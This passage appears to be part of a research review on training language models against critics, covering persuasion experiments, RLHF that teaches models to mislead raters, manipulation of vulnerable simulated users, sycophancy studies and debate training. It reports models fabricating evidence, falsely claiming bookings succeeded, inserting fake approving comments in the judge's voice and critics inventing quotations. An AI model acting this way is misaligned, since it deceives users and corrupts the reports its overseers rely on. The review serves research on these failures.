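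Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models played the original poster and judged whether each reply would succeed. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini, the audience in El and Zou's experiment, scored lowest. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility, such as expertise. They also agreed with one another much more than with people, so testing a persuader on a second model does not show that it would work on people.

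*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 391 people with simulated counterparts who read the same Reddit comments. When given a person's initial opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in predicting the final one. However, the simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real people did, and by smaller amounts, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing. Demographic and personality details did not consistently help. People also disagreed with one another about the comments, so part of the failure reflects how hard individuals are to predict.

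Simulated audiences may also be too easy to move. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated readers overstate the effect of rewriting a headline and that simulated customers express half as much resistance as real people who did not buy.

These problems matter less for studying what a generator learns from a given critic. If a simulated juror responds to invented confessions, the experiment can show whether a prosecutor learns to invent them, even if no real juror would respond to them. El and Zou also point out that AI assistants may increasingly shop on people's behalf, in which case a model would be the real audience.

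A better experiment would also measure whether the audience ended up closer to the truth. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* does this with a measure called belief misalignment. Suppose a house buyer's beliefs start at a distance of 2 from the truth and are at 2, 1 and 0 after three successive turns. The average change per turn is −0.67, and the negative score means the seller has informed the buyer. A positive score means the seller has misled the buyer, even if only by selecting true facts, which a count of fabrications would miss. This measure agreed well with human ratings of deception.

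### Did the rewards favour falsehood or only fail to penalise it?

Wei and colleagues instructed the juror that prosecutors might withhold evidence, but that whatever they revealed "is always true". This matters a great deal to a juror that follows the rules of probability. Suppose a genuine written confession exists in 50% of cases with a guilty defendant and 1% of cases with an innocent one. A juror who starts at 10% and trusts the confession should move to

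(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 85%

If prosecutors without a genuine confession invent one a fifth of the time, a juror who knows this should raise its estimate of guilt only from 10% to 24%. If they always invent one, a confession carries no information and the juror should stay at 10%. A co-trained juror could learn to discount confessions as fabrications became more common, but this juror was frozen and instructed to trust them.

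The results do not show that loops favour falsehood in general. Honest strategies also moved the juror, and a penalty reduced the dishonest ones. In El and Zou's experiment, models could be chosen more often while inventing fewer figures. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, likewise found that the outcome depends on the critic. When only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with the rest.

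But falsehood has an advantage when the audience cannot check what it hears. A prosecutor has a limited number of true facts, which may not include the one the juror wants, but can invent whatever the juror asks for, as happened with the confession note. This fits the higher rate of fabrication against the stubborn juror. A reward for persuasion alone can therefore favour falsehood.

El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem. Neither study gave its simulated audience a way to check claims. To test this directly, researchers could train the same prosecutors against two jurors, only one of whom could see the list of evidence.

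## Experiments with human participants

People respond to arguments differently from simulated audiences, so researchers have also tested models on people. Their experiments bear on whether rewarding approval teaches a model to mislead, whether a critic that selects for persuasion makes a model more convincing, and whether people reward flattery. Only one experiment covers every step from human judgments, through training, to the effect on human judges, and its training set-up had serious faults.

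### Approval without accuracy

RLHF rewards answers that look correct to people, so a model could earn more reward by becoming more convincing when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this effect on two tasks. In one, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In the other, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs to solve hard algorithmic problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

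For the story questions, the researchers trained against two frozen reward models in separate runs. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs, there were too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

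The answers to questions about stories were judged by 35 freelancers, who could consult the story and had three minutes for each question. The programs were judged by ten engineering and computer science students, who could run them and had ten minutes for each. Nobody told the raters whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
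|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdict-based reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their errors were. In the first run, raters misjudged the trained model's answers more than half the time.

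Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's inventions more relevant and its arguments more consistent. The trained coding model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

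Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled raters far less often. This supports the view that flaws in the reward caused the effect. Wen and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that the effect arises from standard RLHF, without any set-up designed to produce it.

### Faults in the training set-up

Other researchers planning to build on the published code found that it cut each story to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. For most questions, the remaining text was not enough to identify the correct option. The reward models received none of the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. An appendix lists the training input as the question and answer options, but the paper does not discuss the missing text.

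A model in this position can do little except guess and argue well. When the paper's critics repeated the training with the general reward model, the generator ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time. Its reward rose while its accuracy slipped, as in the original.

They then switched to a model that could read longer texts, gave the full story to both the generator and the reward model, and had the generator reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In a further run, they removed the story text again but kept the other two changes. Accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but the new model or the reasoning step must also have helped reverse the original result.

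The original authors replied that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They also said they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Such lack of time is a real problem for human oversight, but the raters in their own study did have the story, so the critic used in training had less information than the people it stood for. The authors still describe the deception as unintended, though they now also call the experiment a "model organism", meaning an example of a failure built for study.

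The human ratings on the story task are still valid for the models that people saw. They show that wrong answers can become more convincing when the generator lacks the facts and the critic cannot check them, much as in the courtroom experiments with a simulated juror. They are poor evidence about RLHF in which the generator and critic both have the relevant text. The corrected run doesn't show whether the same effect occurs in that case, because it involved no human raters. The model from that run was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether its errors had become harder to spot. The verdict-based reward model had also been trained without the stories, and nobody repeated the run with it.

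The programming result has withstood criticism better. Truncation affected about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens may have cut some programs short. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training. However, the reward came from two easy tests, chosen because raters write similar ones. The result shows that a generator trained to pass a weak check will also mislead people who use much the same check. It is weaker evidence about reward models trained on human approval, and it rests on only ten raters.

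### Feedback from the users themselves

Developers can also train on the ratings that users give to answers in their own conversations. Williams and Carroll point out that a user's messages can reveal what that particular user would like to hear. By contrast, a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

Their experiments used a loop of this kind with simulated users. In each round, they collected rated conversations, trained the model towards those with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down, and began again with the updated model. The main result was that the model learned to manipulate a vulnerable 2% of users and behaved well with everyone else.

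Even such a small group can affect what the generator learns. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouraging a harmful wish raises their ratings by 0.5 but lowers everyone else's by 0.5. Encouraging everyone would change the average rating by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, while encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.01. In each conversation with a vulnerable user, though, encouragement raises the reward by the full 0.5. A generator that can recognise those conversations can therefore learn to encourage harmful wishes only in them.

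In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Williams and Carroll then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned a less obvious way to earn approval that the filter missed. It talked users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

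Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce harmful encouragement in therapy-style conversations, even when they made up to 75% of the data, though it did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on exploitable feedback, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Tests whose prompts contain no signs of vulnerability are unlikely to reveal a habit that depends on those signs.

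These results depend on how language models imitate users, and Williams and Carroll acknowledge that some of their scenarios are unrealistic. Repeated training on real people in such situations would have been expensive and ethically difficult. Williams and Carroll cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as a reason to take their results more seriously, but after the reanalysis, that study offers less support than it seemed to.

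### A critic trained on changes of opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a critic from real changes of opinion. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations covered 707 issues and averaged nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group.

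The critic was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the participant. At each turn the generator wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This is best-of-n selection, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared this critic with several other ways of making a model more persuasive:

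| Change | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Critic selects replies, open Llama models | +2.32 |
| Critic selects replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open Llama models | +0.26, not distinguishable from zero |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | +1.59 |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 |
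| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.50 |

The critic raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The critic helped commercial models less, possibly because their candidate replies were more alike and gave it less to choose from.

A critic that selects for persuasion can therefore make a model more persuasive to people, but the improvement lasts only while the critic is selecting replies. The one method that trained the generator's weights for persuasion was fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, and it had no detectable effect. Selection is also a mild form of optimisation. Taking the best of 12 replies moves the output about 1.6 nats from the original distribution at each turn, by the formula given earlier. Reinforcement learning against the same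 critic could go much further, as it did with the simulated juror, but the experiment did not include it.

The largest effect in the table comes from comparing two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believe are the same size. OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage and has not published the details. The comparison shows that later training can matter more than size, but not whether a human or AI critic was responsible for the difference.

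### More claims, true or false

The more persuasive models were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers confirmed that its ratings were broadly reliable. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The critic's selection lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points in the Llama models. Prompting the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. This version was also less accurate in general than the older one. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate but not more persuasive.

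The evidence suggests that this pattern arises because a model producing many claims gets more of them wrong, rather than because false claims persuade better. Each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of agreement, but false claims had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

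The simulated prosecutors in the previous section did gain from fabrication. But they had only a short list of evidence, whereas most political positions have many true points in their favour. Rewarding persuasion may therefore encourage fabrication most when few supporting facts are available, though no experiment has yet directly varied their number.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. In the first study, the debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes, but the models moved opinions 4.6 points further. In a second study, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, and the model still led by 4.1 points.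 To test whether volume mattered, the researchers made the model write messages as short and as slowly as the debaters did, and its lead disappeared.

The limit cut the model's output from about 37 checkable claims per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Still, participants rated the slower model much lower on argument strength and how much they had learned, but only somewhat lower on enjoyment and feeling understood.

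People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. If developers rewarded a generator for changing people's opinions or making them feel they had learned something, it could therefore get more reward by making more claims, and would lose little by getting some of them wrong.

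The models in this study followed a prompt and had no special training in persuasion, so a model does not need a persuasion critic to outperform skilled people at written persuasion. However, developers had already trained these models in other ways, and the study cannot show how much that training contributed.

The effect extended to charitable donations. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with conversations on an unrelated topic, conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and those with professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

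Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. These figures measure how long participants stay persuaded, not whether a model keeps a disposition to persuade.

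### What persuasion tests of newer models measure

Developers and outside researchers increasingly test new models for persuasion, mostly with automated methods. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine such methods on the same fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks ranged from rewriting a text more persuasively to playing a con artist who asks for donations. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation was only 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

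Refusals explain part of the disagreement. A model that refuses to deceive someone scores zero, the same as one that tries and fails. When Dementaviciute and colleagues left refusals out, agreement improved, and they estimated that refusals had lowered it by about a quarter. The type of task also seemed to matter. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation didn't agree with them or with each other.

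A persuasion score depends on both a model's ability to persuade and its willingness to try, and training can change either. If the score rises after the model trains against a critic, the model may have learned to argue better or may refuse less often. A single score does not distinguish these changes, which require different remedies.

Some tests measure only whether models are willing to try to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to argue for actions such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could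 misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways, and Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for this capability.

Comparisons between finished models reveal little about the effect of a critic, because the models also differ in data, size and safety training. Researchers would need to test the same model before and after the stage that uses the critic, as Wen and colleagues did.

### Whether people reward flattery

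A critic built from human ratings will train a model to flatter only if people rate flattering answers higher. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied whether people do so when a model tells users they were right to act as they did, a common form of sycophancy.

They first measured how often 11 models did this. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). All the models have since had successors. The version of GPT-4o tested predated the update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery.

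| Type of message | Number | Models endorsed the user's action | People endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more than people did | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Descriptions of harmful, deceptive or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% | Not compared |

The paper's headline figure is that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is best read alongside the separate results for each type of message, because the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero by design. For the first and third types, the rates also exclude answers that did not clearly endorse or reject the action. For the 3,027 requests for advice, this left a median of 885 answers per model.

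In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues compared replies that endorsed a person's behaviour with replies that condemned it. In two of them, participants imagined having written a Reddit post, then read one reply to it. In the third, 800 people talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

| Outcome of an endorsing reply, compared with a condemning one | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
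|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% and −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% to +15% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% in the first experiment | +13% |

Participants also trusted the endorsing model more, and often described it as objective or fair. Their judgments of the conflict did not depend on whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, or on whether they were told it came from a person or an AI. However, they gave higher ratings to replies they believed a person had written.

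The experiments had no neutral adviser. According to the preprint, one version of GPT-4o was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so participants may have liked endorsement, disliked condemnation, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit readers had reached a clear verdict, which the endorsing reply contradicted. But the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, and the condemning model condemned users whatever they described, so it may have condemned some who had nothing to apologise for.

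The experiments also did not train any model. The instructions produced the flattery, so the ratings show what people would reward but not what a generator would learn from them. The 11 models' high endorsement rates are consistent with training on such ratings, but could also come from agreeable text in the models' original training data.

RLHF could turn a small preference among raters into a large change in a model's behaviour. A reward model usually sets the difference between two answers' scores equal to the log-odds that people choose the first over the second. If raters chose the endorsing answer 55% of the time, the difference would be log(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. In the earlier example of plain and emphatic answers, the same difference raised one style's frequency from 5% to 74% at β = 0.05. The actual percentage of people who would choose the endorsing answer is unknown because each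 participant saw only one kind of reply.

How much flattery training rewards may also depend on who does the rating. The people who compared answers for Bharadwaj and colleagues showed no clear preference for flattery, but the answers flattered invented opinions, not the raters' own. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated replies about their own behaviour, or about behaviour they had been asked to imagine as their own. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that flattery appeals mainly to the person who receives it. If so, training on users' ratings of their own conversations would teach more flattery than training on paid raters' judgments of other people's conversations.

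## Experiments with a critic trained to oppose the generator

A judge that hears only the generator's side is easy to mislead, as the experiment with simulated jurors showed. In debate training, the opposing critic may point out errors that the judge would have missed. But the critic, like the generator, is rewarded for persuading the judge, so training could also teach it to exaggerate.

### How the debate works

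Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy, because the method is meant for tasks that have no answer key.

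In each round, the generator reasons privately and then writes a solution. The opponent critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique. The judge reads the solution and critique, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The generator and critic share one set of weights, and each role gets about half of each training batch.

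Kenton and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLAIF, in which the same judge reads the solution without a critique. They also trained a model with an answer checker instead of the judge, as an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward keeps rising |
| Judge with an opponent critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
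| Answer checker | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker, a gain of only two percentage points. This result comes from four debate runs, three runs with the judge alone and one with the answer checker. The researchers also acknowledge that the reported statistical confidence is too high because they counted several answers to the same problem as independent.

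The difference after the peak matters more because, without an answer key, developers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and so don't know when to stop. The stopping point is less important if a method stays near its peak accuracy.

### Why the critique helps

Kenton and colleagues also measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Accuracy would be misleading, because if the generator were right 75% of the time, a judge that approved every solution would also be right 75% of the time. The coefficient fell steadily when the judge worked alone but remained stable for much longer with an opponent critic.

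A stable judge is useful because training responds to the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose a judge working alone votes for correct solutions 90% of the time and for polished wrong ones 85% of the time. The difference in reward is only 0.05, and a more confident tone could easily outweigh it. If critiques reduce these rates to 80% and 40%, the generator receives less reward overall, but the difference grows to 0.4.

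Without an opponent, the generator learned to write comments in the judge's or the critic's voice that approved its own solution. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The generator also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

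In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds new ones. Nine letters arrive in numerical order during the day, and letter 8 is finished by lunch. The problem is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The generator assumed that letter 9 must come first and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss may deliver it after the secretary has typed some of the older letters. The generator's solution included the comments "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob is the study's name for the critic) and "Easy win", and the judge accepted it.

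These habits carried over easily to new problems. When the judge supplied the reward, the generator's reward was nearly as high on held-out problems as on training problems. The gap was much larger when the answer checker supplied it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A sentence praising the solution can go into any answer, so the generator can learn to include one from relatively few examples.

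Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

### What the opponent critic learned

When the critic was trained to oppose it, the generator no longer posed as the judge late in training, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared problems flawed. The critic often worked well. In one example, the generator had to minimise an expression and chose a value at which the relevant cubic has only one real root, although the problem required three positive roots. The critic explained this in a short paragraph, and the judge correctly rejected the answer.

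But the critic also learned to nitpick, for example by objecting that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such objections rarely won a majority of the votes, but an objection that wins just one vote in eight earns the critic 0.125, while accepting a correct solution earns it close to 0.

This incentive overrode the critic's instructions. The default prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth, and included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way when its prompt was to make the strongest case against the solution.

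Reward could also override harmful instructions. In another test, the generator's prompt included instructions to give wrong answers and hide the mistakes. The generator did so at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. As training continued, it stopped following the instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, probably because it could win votes more easily by solving the problem than by hiding an error.

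The critic wrote more emphatically when it was allowed more words. With a 150-word limit, it used bold type and forceful language and occasionally dominated the debate, though the generator's accuracy remained stable. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues also describe critiques in capital letters with insistent claims that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed. This is to be expected, since a generator that loses every vote earns 0 whether its answers are right or wrong, and so has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore limited critiques, but not the critic's private reasoning, to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to the excess. They regard reward hacking by the critic as the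 default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. A drawback of the limits is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply made the judge more reliable and brought the generator's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. But the same training also made the debate more exaggerated, with the generator using bold type, capitals and accusations in its replies.

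In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether a critic would behave better if its reward depended on the truth. They froze the generator and used the answer key to train two kinds of critic. One only classified solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. The other earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. Recognising an error was evidently easier than convincing this judge of it, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because it seldom changed its verdict.

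### The critic's text is discarded, but its weights remain

The critic exaggerates partly by design. Kenton and colleagues explain that developers would use only the generator's first answer in deployment and discard the critiques and any replies. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, and accept that it may lie if this makes the first answer more reliable. By that standard, nitpicking is harmful only if it misleads the judge often enough to make the reward unreliable.

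However, the generator and the critic are the same model, so discarding the critiques doesn't remove whatever the model learned from writing them. After training with a weak judge, the model might invent quotations when asked to review someone's work, because reviewing is close to the task it was rewarded for. The generator's first answers did not show the critic's style, which suggests that the habits depend on the role. But the researchers examined those answers only on mathematics problems, and did not report how the model behaved as an ordinary assistant or whether the critic's habits appeared without the debate prompt. Using separate weights for the two roles would avoid this problem but take twice as much memory.

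### When critics make spurious objections

Another research group ran a similar experiment in 2026, with less reassuring results about the judge. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model played both the generator and the critic, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was the judge. The generator's accuracy rose during training, and rose more with a critic than without one. But in the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke twice, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions because the critic learned to condemn nearly everything in harsh, emotive language. The critic also learned to call the solution correct at first and then attack it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

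These results are compatible, because a generator can still learn from a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often. However, the main results come from a single random seed, and the group put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

The group blamed the critic's reward, which never favoured honesty, and the critic's advantage in having the last word. The main Google DeepMind experiment had both features, yet its judge remained stable. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the other group's problems and judge solutions almost perfectly. When solutions are nearly always right, a critic can earn reward only by objecting unfairly. Longer critiques may also have contributed, since the other group's critics could write up to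 768 tokens, several times Google DeepMind's longest limit. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou study a related game in which competing provers argue before an estimator. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they too describe misaligned incentives.

### When an untrained critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) trained no models, so they could measure how much a critic contributes before training has changed it. A stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged it. In the debate version, a second copy of the stronger model also commented on the answer. This critic was free to agree with the answer, so it had no incentive to invent objections.

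The measure was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
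| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes are indistinguishable from zero. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that benefited, judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This improvement matters in a training loop because approving a wrong answer rewards whatever made it convincing.

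Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognising wrong answers. The judges in those pairings also did much less checking of their own once a critic joined the debate, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. Adding another round of argument after the critic's independent critique made no measurable difference in any pairing.

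Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability may explain the pattern. A later account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for benefiting as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Either way, a judge that can't check the critic's claims gains little from them. The weakened judge at Google DeepMind had a similar problem when the critic began to invent quotations.

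### Letting an outside check decide

A critic has less reason to bluff if its reward doesn't depend on persuading anyone. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to name one specific thing that was probably wrong with an output, such as a date in a biography. An outside validator then checked that point. The critic received a reward of 1 if the error was real and 0 if it wasn't, and the generator received the opposite. Writing the criticism in capital letters doesn't raise the critic's reward, because the validator checks only whether the error is real.

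The method rests on a simple equivalence. If R(c) is 1 when an output passes check c and 0 when it fails, the output is fully correct only if

min over all c of R(c) = 1

The generator's output passes only if its weakest point does. A perfect critic would find that point every time, so one check would replace hundreds. The generator learns to maximise the probability of passing, and the critic learns to minimise it. The researchers train both with direct preference optimization, collecting new pairs of successful and unsuccessful attempts in each round.

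Wu and colleagues trained models to write short biographies, using FactScore, a system that checks claims against Wikipedia, as the validator. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over biographies of eight sentences:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct (FactScore) | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| Frozen reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
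| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Check the critic's charges (RLAC) | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better than checking every fact and used 5.7 times fewer checks. The test covered 50 people. FactScore both supplied the reward and measured the result, so if the generator had learned to exploit errors in FactScore, the test would not have shown it. In programming, where the validator ran test cases that the critic proposed, RLAC raised average benchmark scores from 50.8 to 53.2 for one model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another.

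The 2025 preprint *RLAC* also reports experiments that removed parts of the method. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the generator ended up less accurate than before training. Training with an adversarial critic therefore still requires a reliable validator.

A frozen critic produced a slightly higher share of correct facts than a co-trained one (0.825 against 0.817, in a smaller model), but partly by making the biographies less informative. They contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 with the co-trained critic and 19.6 before training. The preprint calls this inflated precision, which seems a little harsh because incorrect facts also fell from 12.1 to 3.8. But the generator had clearly learned to avoid charges of error by saying less.

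In programming, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator's final scores on the HumanEval benchmark, 93.3% against 92.1%, differed by only two of its 164 problems.

### Critics that adapt to help the generator

An adaptive critic can also help the generator instead of opposing it. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained one for creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. The generator wrote a draft, the critic commented and the generator revised. A language model judge then scored the exchange on whether the comment identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, and whether that aspect of the text improved. The researchers trained the generator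 to favour its successful revisions over its first drafts. Over three rounds, they alternated between training the generator and training the critic.

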